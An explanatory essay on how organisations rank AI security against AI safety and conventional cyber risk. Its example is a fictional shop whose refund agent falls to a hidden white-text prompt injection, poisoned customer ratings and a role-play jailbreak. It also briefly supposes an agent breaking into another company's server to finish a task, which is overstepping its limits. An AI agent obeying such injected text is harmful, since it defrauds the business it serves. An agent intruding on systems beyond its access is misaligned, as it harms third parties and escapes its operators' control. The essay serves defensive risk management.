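# How organisations can prioritise AI security alongside AI safety and information security

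## The three kinds of risk and who manages them

An organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) faces three kinds of risk, each managed by a different field. AI safety deals with the harm an AI system can do by accident. AI security deals with outsiders who can trick the system into doing harm. Information security deals with outsiders who can break into the organisation's computers by routes that don't depend on AI, such as a stolen password or an unpatched server. The three fields usually compete for one budget and for the attention of the same few managers, who have to decide what comes first.

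Inconsistent vocabulary makes these risks harder to sort. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) points out that people often use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably, and that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts even deliberate misuse of AI as a safety matter. Researchers also disagree about which field contains which. Still, two questions are enough to sort most risks for everyday purposes.

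### Two questions

The first question is whether there is an adversary. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes this question from older industries. In nuclear power, safety work is meant to prevent accidents and security work is meant to stop people who intend harm, and negotiators have handled the two separately.

Lin and colleagues also distinguish safety from security by intent, using the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation at his end. If noise has garbled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But the checksum does not protect against an attacker, Eve, who can rewrite the message and calculate a new checksum that passes Bob's check. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on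 a secret key which only she and Bob hold.

The second question is whether the weakness lies in the model's learned behaviour or in ordinary software, accounts, networks and people. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training, so a flaw in that behaviour can rarely be traced to a faulty line of code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses much the same test. AI is software and inherits many of the weaknesses of software, but the catalogue covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-driven part. It also leaves out flaws that cause trouble without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

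| | No adversary | An adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakness in learned behaviour** | AI safety hazard | AI security threat |
| **Weakness in ordinary software, accounts, networks or people** | Ordinary IT fault | Conventional cyber risk |

The bottom-left box contains crashed servers and billing bugs, which IT departments have dealt with for decades. These problems play little part in the argument over priorities.

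Lin and colleagues use only the first question, so their definition of AI security also covers a stolen login to the computers that train a model. The table puts that login under conventional cyber risk. The table's narrower definition has a practical advantage because the remedy for a stolen login is much the same whether or not the computers train a model.

The first question is hard to answer for some users. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, and give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of what can follow. It seems simplest to count these users as adversaries, since they type what an attacker would type.

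### One company, three failures

Fellside, a fictional company, sells camping equipment online. It rents a language model from an AI developer and has turned it into an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools. The agent reads the customer-service inbox, looks up customer records and issues refunds.

A customer emails to say that a tent pole has snapped and to ask whether the shop still takes returns on the stove she bought in spring. She wants a new pole, but the agent refunds both the tent and the stove. This is an AI safety hazard because nobody meant any harm and the fault lies in how the model handles muddled English.

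Fellside's first AI security threat comes from another customer, who sends a complaint with an extra line at the bottom in white text on a white background. In it, the customer falsely claims that the warehouse has received the returned goods and says that the agent should refund the order in full. Fellside's staff would never see the line, but the model reads it, and the agent pays the refund.

In the last failure, a thief sends a Fellside supervisor a link to a fake login page, collects her password, signs in to the refund system under her name and pays himself. This is conventional cyber risk, because the attack does not depend on a model and would have worked just as well before Fellside bought any AI.

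All three failures appear on the bank statement as refunds that should not have gone out, but their fixes have little in common. Fellside could test the agent on more badly written emails, make it check the warehouse's own records before paying, or require a second proof of identity at login. Each of these measures is a control (some people say "mitigation"), and each mainly addresses one of the three failures. A rule in the payment software that holds large refunds until a second person approves them would reduce the harm from all three. A control that reduces more than one kind of risk is a shared control, and it makes it harder to give each team its own separate list of controls.

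### Terms from the security side

Information security specialists protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. Confidentiality means only the right people can see something, integrity means nobody has tampered with it, and availability means it works when people need it. At Fellside, that means addresses stay private, the agent follows only Fellside's instructions, and the inbox gets answered. The triad applies quite well to attacks on AI but badly to accidents. When the agent refunded the stove, no secret had leaked, nobody had tampered with anything and the system was running.

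The white text was a prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals against equating the two attacks. He gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve him. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fully preventable, and he advises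 organisations to limit what a successful attack can do.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. In guidance written with partner agencies abroad, the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber security and signals intelligence agency, describes it as manipulating training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns. Attackers can also poison a model through feedback. Suppose Fellside retrained its agent on customer ratings, and a group of fraudsters gave top marks every time the agent paid without asking for a photograph of the damage. The retrained agent might then stop asking for photographs.

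Least privilege means giving a person, program or agent only the access that its task needs. David C cites a strict version for language models, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this version, a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A company would not let a stranger issue refunds, so it should not let a model issue them while reading a stranger's email. Fellside's agent breaks this rule by design, because the company bought it to read strangers' emails and pay refunds. The most Fellside can do without giving up the product is to narrow the agent's access, for example to the sender's own record and orders.

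### Two cases that sort badly

Suppose a thief uses an engineer's stolen password to copy a model's weights. Fellside rents its model, so this is mainly a risk for its supplier, but a grave one. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, describe the weights as the crown jewels of a developer's work because they contain the return on everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing power. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that the RAND team examined compromised credentials as one of the routes to theft.

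The table classes this as a conventional cyber risk because the thief exploited an account. The first defence is also conventional. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, partly because unauthorised access can lead to model theft. But the organisation's loss is specific to AI, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. Vassilev and colleagues list this attack as fine-tuning circumvention. Their catalogue also includes unauthorised access to information about weights, under "privacy compromise".

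A model can also be stolen more slowly, through its answers. The Australian guidance gives the hypothetical example of an insurer whose competitor repeatedly queries its quotation model and builds an approximate copy from the responses. This is an AI security threat because the attacker needs no password and learns everything from the model's behaviour. Thefts of two similar models can therefore fall into different risk categories. That is tolerable if the categories are used to decide who fixes the vulnerability, but they are a poor guide to how much the theft matters. The security team that guards the password may need someone from the AI side to tell it what the model file is worth.

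The other awkward case is a user who manipulates a model into producing material that harms a third party. For example, a Fellside customer might use elaborate role-play to get the agent to draft a convincing fake delivery notice, then send it to a neighbour, who types in her card details. This harms the neighbour, who has never dealt with Fellside, but leaves Fellside's records intact and its agent still answering email.

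Qi and colleagues would find both safety and security in this story. They define safety as protecting the outside world from the system, and security as protecting the system from malicious people. Here a malicious person got past the system's restrictions (a jailbreak) and harmed the outside world. Vassilev and colleagues added a category for this, "misuse enablement", alongside breaches of availability, integrity and privacy. Lin and colleagues call it a security matter because the user acted on purpose. Under the two questions, it is an AI security threat because an adversary is targeting learned behaviour. The label is slightly awkward, because much of the defence consists of training the model to refuse, which is traditionally safety work.

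The choice of field also affects how seriously people take a jailbreak. Critics say that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb is too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security point of view, the guardrail is worth protecting in itself. They argue that its failure matters even when the immediate harm is modest, because the same failure in a more capable model could do more harm.

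### Three meanings of "AI security"

"AI security" has at least three meanings, and only one matches the top-right box of the table. It can mean protecting AI systems from attack, using AI for cyber attack or defence (such as searching login records for signs of an intruder), or protecting AI laboratories from theft, especially by foreign states that want the model weights.

NIST separates the first two meanings in its *Cyber AI Profile*, a set of guidelines it released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile has three focus areas: securing AI systems, conducting cyber defence with AI, and thwarting cyber attacks that use AI. The first area corresponds to the first meaning, though it also covers ordinary weaknesses, and the other two areas belong to the second meaning. RAND's work on model weights is an example of the third meaning.

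A budget line marked "AI security" could pay for any of these. If Fellside buys a product that uses AI to spot suspicious logins, it may well catch the thief with the supervisor's password, but it will do nothing about white text in an email. A board that sees "AI security" listed as a completed purchase may not realise that the second risk remains.

### Who owns each risk

Aviation clearly separates safety from security. One group enforces technical standards and operating procedures, while another screens passengers and reinforces cockpit doors. Qi and colleagues note that the two systems draw on different expertise and resources. The division of labour in AI is less settled, with a common pattern but many exceptions.

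Conventional cyber risk normally belongs to the security team, under a chief information security officer. Managers judge that team by whether break-ins happen, how fast it notices and contains them, how quickly it patches known vulnerabilities and what the auditors find.

At a company that develops models, a safety or alignment team manages AI safety hazards. Fellside would probably have nobody in that role. The product manager who runs the agent is responsible for its mistakes, perhaps with a colleague from legal or compliance involved. The usual measures are averages, such as the share of emails handled correctly, the rate of complaints and the money refunded in error.

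AI security threats have the least clear owner. They may be managed by the security team, the engineers who build the AI system, or a red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems to find weak points. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through. This figure means little unless they also state how many attempts they made and of what kind. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence, is a far harder test than a set of older, known attacks.

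The same control can do well by one of these yardsticks and badly by another. Qi and colleagues explain that accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so it makes sense to count them and bring the average down, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. A fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses may be one that an attacker can trigger every time. A filter on a model's answers can therefore reduce accidental harm and still fail against the first determined attacker. Qi and colleagues think it a mistake to dismiss such a filter as worthless, and recommend assessing it separately against accidents and against attacks.

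At Fellside, the product manager's figures could look excellent for months while the white-text weakness went unfixed, because hardly anyone had tried to exploit it. Handing the problem to the security team may not help immediately either. David C has noticed that many security professionals who know web applications well assume prompt injection is conceptually similar to SQL injection. He wants them, and whoever owns the risk, to understand that no product will eliminate prompt injection entirely.

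The teams' findings come together, if at all, in the risk register, the organisation's list of risks, each with an owner, a rating and planned controls. One common rating is expected annual loss, which is the number of times an event is expected each year multiplied by its average cost. Fellside can calculate this for mistaken refunds, which happen often enough to estimate both figures. But it has only one case of the white text, so whoever fills in the register has to guess the rating.

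## Arguments about whether AI security belongs to safety or to information security

Fellside's white-text attack now has a line in the risk register and a guessed rating, but it still needs an owner. That could be the product manager, who already answers for the agent's mistakes, or the security team, because somebody is attacking the company. Researchers and officials have much the same argument about where AI security belongs as a field. Some put it inside safety, others put it inside information security, and at least one speaker expects AI security to absorb information security. Others treat safety and security as separate fields, which leaves them to decide how closely the two should work together.

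Part of this disagreement is about terminology, which a company can safely ignore. It matters to Fellside because taking one of these positions literally would leave some work undone.

### AI security as part of safety

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), written with the help of over 100 independent experts, uses "safety" about as broadly as anyone. Its glossary defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Its definition of robustness includes withstanding malicious users who try to make a system act harmfully, a clause that was not in the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025). The white text is a safety problem under these definitions.

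Both editions still define security separately, as resilience to technical interference such as cyber attacks or leaks of source code. Theft of a model's weights would presumably count as a security problem, so even this broad sense of safety doesn't cover everything an attacker can do.

The case for using "AI safety" broadly, to cover attacks as well as accidents, starts with the harm to the victim. If Fellside's agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the customer is no better off if it was an accident than if an attacker caused it. Lin and colleagues trace the broad usage to the mid-2000s, when people who worried about hypothetical superintelligent systems used "AI safety" to mean protecting humanity from them. Human attackers were not their main concern, but when attacks on AI became a practical problem, part of the field extended the term to cover them. Lin and colleagues accept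 the broad usage for public debate and high-level policy but want a narrower one for technical work.

The trouble with it shows up in testing. Qi and colleagues describe accident prevention and defence against attack as two different mathematical problems. Write θ for the model's settings, x for an input, and L(θ, x) for the harm that follows when the model responds to x. Someone trying to prevent accidents wants the θ that gives the smallest average harm over the inputs that ordinary use produces:

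min over θ of average L(θ, x)

Someone defending against an attacker wants the θ that gives the smallest possible worst case, over every input the attacker could send:

min over θ of (max over x of L(θ, x))

A team can find that its agent performs very well on average and still learn almost nothing about its worst failures. Suppose Fellside tests its agent on 5,000 old emails, and about one email in a million triggers a particular fault. The test has roughly a one in 200 chance of including such an email, but a fraudster who discovers wording that triggers the fault can send it again and again.

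Developers' own training methods have the same bias. Qi and colleagues describe a developer collecting a large set of requests that the model should refuse, then training the model to comply with them less often. This works against people who ask plainly, but much less well against someone who keeps rewording the request until the model complies.

Qi and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that a team that treats attacks as a safety matter may overlook the attacker. They searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. This is weak evidence, because anyone who treats attacks as a safety matter would discuss them under that name. Medical devices are a better example. Manufacturers in the United States already had to follow risk-management rules meant to keep devices safe, yet in 2014 the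 Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure that they considered cyber security. Congress made considering it a legal requirement in 2022.

A safety team can also define its own job too narrowly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, objects that reliability is related to safety but isn't the same thing. If Fellside told its agent to pay only when a customer sends a photograph of the damage, the agent might follow that rule perfectly, and so score very well on reliability, while turning away every customer who can't take a photograph.

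### AI security as part of information security

One practical argument for placing AI security under information security is that Fellside already pays people to watch for intruders, decide who can see which records and investigate when something goes wrong. These people habitually assume that somebody is trying to get round whatever they build, a possibility the product manager's averages leave out. NIST's framework for managing AI risk also partly supports this placement. It treats safety and security as separate qualities of a trustworthy system and, as Qi and colleagues note, refers readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for ideas about safety, and to NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework for security. But this advice is about where to find methods, and doesn't commit NIST to the view that one field contains the other.

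The danger is that the security team will look for a flaw to patch. This habit comes from attacks such as SQL injection, a database attack that David C contrasts with prompt injection. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL databases but few had defended themselves. A decade of break-ins led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare. The main remedy was the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves gaps for the user's entries. The database treats whatever fills a gap as a value, even if it looks like a command. Once a site does this everywhere, the team can consider the flaw fixed.

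A language model has no equivalent of those gaps, because the company's instructions and the stranger's email reach it as one run of text. Researchers are trying to detect injected instructions, to train models to give the company's instructions priority, and to mark the untrusted parts of a prompt. David C says all three impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. He is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. If Fellside's security team only strips out white text, the next fraudster can write the same false claim in black text as a postscript.

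David C proposes another comparison from the security textbooks, the "confused deputy", which is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix the classic cases, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and would rather plan for the trick to succeed. The designer should assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow, and should restrict those tools with ordinary code that doesn't rely on the model. The company should also log failed attempts to use the tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

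Every item on that list is standard information security practice. David C works for a national cyber security agency and writes for security professionals, so his article gives little support for taking the work away from them. It does show that they would have to stop expecting a complete fix. His remark that many colleagues misunderstand prompt injection is one expert's impression, and he doesn't say how many.

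A second omission is harm that no attacker causes. Security teams often begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, how and why. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this method is unsuited to measuring the hazards an AI system creates. Like Qi and colleagues, she treats security as protecting the system and safety as protecting the world outside it. A threat model of Fellside's agent would probably list the white text, the poisoned ratings and the supervisor's stolen password. It would leave out the customer who wanted a tent pole and got a refund on her stove, because that error involved no attack.

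Khlaaf similarly criticises the scores that security teams use. Some researchers had proposed paying outsiders to report harmful AI behaviour and ranking the reports with DREAD, a scheme for scoring security threats. She replies that DREAD and the better-known Common Vulnerability Scoring System rate vulnerabilities one at a time and don't examine the design of the whole system. A design can be harmful without containing anything that a security analyst would call a vulnerability. Critics have also found the scores subjective.

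She also objects to the way AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming". In information security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term to mean probing a model for harmful answers and correcting the model later, which Khlaaf would call boundary testing or stress testing. If a supplier told Fellside's board that it had "red-teamed" the model, the directors could easily believe that someone had checked whether Fellside's staff would notice a fraud in progress.

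Khlaaf proposes putting threat modelling inside a larger safety assessment. A threat can count as one type of hazard, so a safety framework can often include the threat model. This is a stricter form of the first position, and it would cover the stove example. But her framework rates each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity, and when there is an attacker, the probability is the harder of the two to estimate. The white-text trick was rare until one customer tried it, and it could happen daily by the weekend if he posts it online. Khlaaf leaves the question of how to estimate likelihood to future research.

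Governments have faced a similar choice. In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported on the UK's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Experts warned that a narrow security framing might leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. Some safety work seemed to continue despite the new name, including efforts to stop AI from generating child sexual abuse material.

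### Information security as part of AI security

In *Cyber security is a subset of AI security*, a talk for the Black Hat MEA security conference, Farlow expects cyber security to become a subset of AI security soon, the reverse of the usual hierarchy. She draws on a study of 91 recorded AI security incidents. She thinks existing cyber security frameworks are insufficient for threats to AI, which need new risk models, and that security professionals should worry about AI security ahead of AI safety.

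One argument for the idea is that if a model sorts the email, checks the logins and scans files for malware, an attacker will have to deal with a model at some point. In one of Farlow's examples, attackers use poisoned data to get past a malware classifier. A team that knew only about passwords and patches would struggle to explain how they did it.

Farlow's other main example seems to point the opposite way. Attackers have hidden malicious payloads inside open-source AI models, but such a payload is ordinary hostile code in a new kind of file, and much of the defence is the old rule against running files from strangers. Some attacks also don't target AI, even as its use spreads. The thief who phished Fellside's supervisor, for example, never touched a model. If Fellside reorganised around Farlow's forecast today, it would be most likely to neglect routine work such as patching servers and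 requiring a second proof of identity. Farlow runs a company that specialises in AI and cyber security, and she describes her claim as a "hot take".

### Separate fields, divided by intent

Lin and colleagues would decide whether a problem belongs to safety or security by asking whether anyone intended harm. Their examples, a checksum and an authentication code, represent two sets of tools. Engineers use error-detecting and error-correcting codes when they expect noise, and cryptography when they expect an adversary. If safety and security in AI differ in the same way, an organisation that confuses them may buy the wrong tools. Lin and colleagues therefore expect clearer definitions to help funders and other organisations decide where money should go.

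They also compare an AI system to a building. Structural engineers keep it standing and security staff keep burglars out, but locks don't make up for faulty wiring. Similarly, a self-driving car may drive well in normal conditions and still be open to remote hacking, while a medical system may keep patient data fully secure and still give biased diagnoses. A company that tested either product only for safety or only for security would have no grounds for confidence about the other property.

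However, the tools in the message analogy overlap. An authentication code detects noise as well as tampering by Eve, because Bob's check will fail whichever of them changed the text, so Alice could drop the checksum and lose very little. The authentication code can't repair a garbled message the way an error-correcting code can, and it doesn't show Bob whether Eve or noise changed the text. So even in this textbook case, the person who finds a problem may not know who should handle it.

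Fellside would soon face this problem. Its agent too readily accepts customers' claims that their goods have reached the warehouse, so it can issue a wrong refund to an honest customer who has misread a tracking page or to a fraudster who still has the parcel. The weakness is the same in both cases, but a strict division by intent would send the honest mistake to the product manager and the fraud to the security team. Someone would have to decide whether the customer was lying before either could take responsibility for the weakness.

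An agent can also cause a security breach without an attacker's involvement, for example by breaking into another company's server to finish a task. Judged by intent, this is an accident, but the company that owns the server will treat it as a break-in and will need people who know how to handle one.

The usual objection to separating safety from security is strongest here. If two teams look after one weakness, they may both build a warehouse check, or each may assume that the other has built it. Chris Sestito, who founded the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that overly rigid definitions could backfire, and that sorting problems into a bias side and a content side can get "out of control very quickly". He has a commercial interest in AI security, but people without one have made similar complaints. Khlaaf blames silos for AI researchers borrowing safety and security techniques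 without learning their limits. Even in the nuclear industry, the standard example of separation, the International Atomic Energy Agency has suggested that the safety and security communities would gain from working together more.

Lin and colleagues define AI safety and AI security separately, but they also call for mixed teams, for testers who look for accidental failures and exploitable weaknesses together, and for monitoring that can detect both. They describe how a safety flaw can give an attacker a way in, and how fixing one problem can introduce another. Their distinction is one of definition, and they don't argue for separate departments.

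### Separate fields, managed together

Qi and colleagues start from the same distinction but care less about which terms people use. They want anyone who manages AI risk to name safety objectives and security objectives explicitly, because a listener may understand a word more narrowly than the speaker intended. For example, if researchers call for "AI safety" rules and assume these will cover attacks, officials from a field that separates safety from security may write rules about accidents alone. The US National Science Foundation's research programme on safe learning systems already makes this separation, explicitly excluding work on securing the systems against adversaries.

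Translation makes it harder to distinguish safety from security, because Chinese and Russian each have one word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). When American officials considered sharing nuclear knowledge with other countries, they often found it easier to share safety technology, because details of security measures could expose weaknesses in American security. They could do this only if everyone understood which of the two they were offering.

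The argument for managing AI safety and security jointly is that each affects the other. A safety measure gives no protection against an attacker who can switch it off, so safety work depends on some security work being done first. The two can also conflict. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks, can make the model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs. If Fellside's security team asked for adversarial training and looked only at the attack success rate, the product manager might learn about the loss of accuracy from a rise in complaints. Someone has to look at both the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary inputs before deciding whether to use it.

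A security team can also neglect safety by rejecting a simple measure that would have prevented accidents. Qi and colleagues note that in security research, a single successful adaptive attack is often enough to discredit a proposed defence. That standard is sensible for defences against attackers, but Fellside would be foolish to apply it to a prompt meant to prevent mistakes by having the agent reread a confusing email before paying.

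Taken literally, "consider both" also leaves a gap, because it doesn't settle whether Fellside should spend its next £10,000 on the warehouse check or on login security. Qi and colleagues don't offer a rule for choosing. Joint management could also become a formality. If one committee oversees everything and its chair has spent 20 years in information security, the accident figures may get five minutes at the end of the meeting. A combined framework can put both subjects on the agenda, but the organisation still has to find the expertise it lacks.

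### Separate tests from a shared budget

The case for keeping the fields apart is strongest in measurement. Fellside needs a test on ordinary emails, including badly written ones, scored by how often the agent gets the refund right. It also needs someone to attack the agent, adjust the attack after each failure and report the worst thing the agent did. A good result on one test is little evidence of a good result on the other. Averaging the two would be misleading, because a few successful attacks would barely change a score that included thousands of correct refunds. Checks on passwords and servers need a third set of skills.

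Fellside does not need three departments for this work. It could leave the email tests with the product manager, hire an outside specialist for a week to attack the agent, and keep the security team on the logins. It should avoid giving one person all three jobs just because the jobs share a heading in the accounts.

The case for separate budgets is much weaker. The rule that a second person must approve large refunds serves all three teams, but if each team has its own budget, each may decide that its share of the benefit doesn't justify the cost. One manager with all three sets of results could see the whole benefit and pay for the rule once. She should also name a single owner for the agent's tendency to accept whatever customers say about the warehouse, whether the next customer to benefit from it is confused or dishonest.

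## Theory: ranking attacks against accidents

The manager with all three sets of results still has to rank the risks. At Fellside, she must compare hundreds of small refund mistakes with a white-text fraud that has happened once and a password theft that may never happen again. She could sort the risks on a coloured grid or express each as a yearly cost. Both methods work fairly well for accidents but much less well for attacks, because attackers can study Fellside's defences and change their plans.

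### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Someone puts each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour, usually green, yellow or red, sets the risk's priority. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists some good reasons to use one. Non-specialists understand it easily, and it can cover injuries, pollution and financial losses together if analysts can express them all in a common unit such as money. But the Ministry of Defence warns that a matrix is for comparing issues within one system and is a poor guide to the absolute size of a risk.

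A risk matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls range compression. Suppose one cell covers 0.1 to 1 event a year and losses of $1m to $10m. A risk that occurs 0.11 times a year and costs $1.1m each time loses the company an average of $121,000 a year. A risk that occurs 0.9 times a year and costs $9m each time loses it $8.1m, 67 times as much, but falls in the same cell. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction ("less than 10%", for example) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

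For most pairs, the colours don't show which risk is bigger, though this doesn't mean that matrices get nine pairs in ten wrong. Suppose a grid has four cells, with likelihood and severity each running from zero to a maximum and divided halfway, and risks are spread evenly over it. A quarter of the risks land in the low cell, a quarter in the high cell and half in the two medium cells. Every high risk is bigger than every low one, but a medium risk can be smaller than a low one or bigger than a high one. So the colours reliably rank only the low-high pairs, which are one pair in eight (2 × ¼ × ¼).

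A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that loses an ounce five times an hour and another that loses ten pounds once a week. The first adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second, but the matrix ranks the second higher.

Cox warns that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe. Many of Fellside's risks follow that pattern. Suppose its grid divides frequency at ten events a year and severity at £1,000 an event. Nine losses of £900 a year would be rated low, although they cost £8,100 in total. A hundred losses of £5 a year would be rated medium, although they cost £500 in total. One loss of £20,000 every ten years would also be rated medium, although it averages £2,000 a year.

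There is also no scientific method for deciding where the lines go, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine. Most of the industry papers it reviewed had coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells contained smaller risks than some yellow ones. Weather forecasters have tried to make the method more rigorous. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) derives warning levels from probabilistic forecasts. This requires a trustworthy probability, which Fellside does not have for the white text. A matrix is probably best used only to show the board a ranking worked out by other means.

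### Expected annual loss

The main alternative is to rank by expected annual loss, which is yearly frequency times average cost. If Fellside's agent misreads 400 emails a year and each mistake costs £45 on average, the expected annual loss is £18,000. If a thief gets into the refund system once every five years and takes £60,000, the figure is £12,000, so the mistakes rank first by a small margin.

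When a risk can turn out in several ways, the analyst multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines AI risk as the expected size of the harm over a stated period. In symbols, with p(ω) for the probability of an outcome ω and L(ω) for the harm it does:

R = sum over all ω of p(ω) × L(ω)

The definition is tidy, but the monitoring system doesn't directly observe R, p or L, so all three have to come from estimates.

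Expressing a risk as a sum of money instead of a colour lets Fellside compare it with the price of a control. It also makes disagreements easier to find. Two managers who both write "medium" may have quite different frequencies in mind, which they will discover as soon as they write numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out a six-step method and applies it to cyber attacks that use AI, makes a similar case for numbers and adds that they let people compare AI risks with better-studied risks in other industries.

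The white text shows where the method breaks down. The fraudulent refund was £180. If someone uses the trick twice a year, the expected annual loss is £360, and Fellside can largely ignore it. If the customer posts the trick online and 20 people a week copy him, the expected annual loss is £187,200. The agent is equally vulnerable in both cases. The loss depends on how many people learn the trick and choose to use it, which testing the agent can't reveal.

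### Attackers respond to defences

American methods for ranking terrorist threats have often used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox objects that the formula ignores correlations between the three terms. An attacker is more likely to attempt an attack that is easy and rewarding. Cox prefers a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks a defence with those responses in mind.

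Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can respond to a risk estimate and make it wrong. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who has seen the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail, so he chooses the third. A less confident attacker might copy whatever the defender thinks most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true.

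Keeping the register secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In Brown and Cox's example, he has two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded and nobody had prepared for it. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000 if it succeeds, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

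The obvious advice is to protect against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which works 30% of the time. Protecting against B alone now saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. The same figures give these expected deaths for three kinds of attacker:

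| Defence | Attacker can't do useful research | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which attacker she faces has no single correct probability to use. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that defence is light protection against both plans, but it doubles the expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing useful.

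Records of past attacks can mislead for a related reason. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender has only the bottom row of this table, while the attackers know the other two:

| | Plan A succeeded | Plan B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

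Plan B is easier than Plan A for both groups, but A looks four times as dangerous because the skilled attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender spends her money on stopping A, the skilled attackers will move to B and succeed more often than before. Fellside could misread its log in the same way if bored customers make most of the attempts on the agent while practised thieves concentrate on passwords.

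A company that wants a likelihood anyway can calculate one from the attacker's side. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, put accidents and attacks into one model. Fire has an ordinary probability. For an attack, the defender takes a set of controls, e, and works out what each possible attack would be worth to someone who can see those controls. She doesn't know the attacker's tastes or beliefs, so she simulates thousands of plausible attackers and counts how many would choose each attack. If T*(e) is the best attack for an attacker drawn at random, the likelihood of attack t is

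p(t | e) = P(T*(e) = t)

She repeats the calculation for every set of controls she could afford and lawfully use, then picks the best set. Unlike the simple formula, this method accounts for how the likelihood changes whenever the controls change.

Rios Insua and colleagues try this on a real document-management company with 60 staff and 90 computers, using simplified and disguised data. The attacker is a rival who might flood the company's website with traffic to win over its customers. The researchers treat computer viruses as unintentional, because most viruses spread everywhere and reach the company more or less at random. Fellside could do the same with attacks by criminals who try stolen passwords on every online shop they can find. Those attacks are deliberate, but nobody is studying Fellside in particular, so the number of attacks last year is a reasonable guide to the number next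 year.

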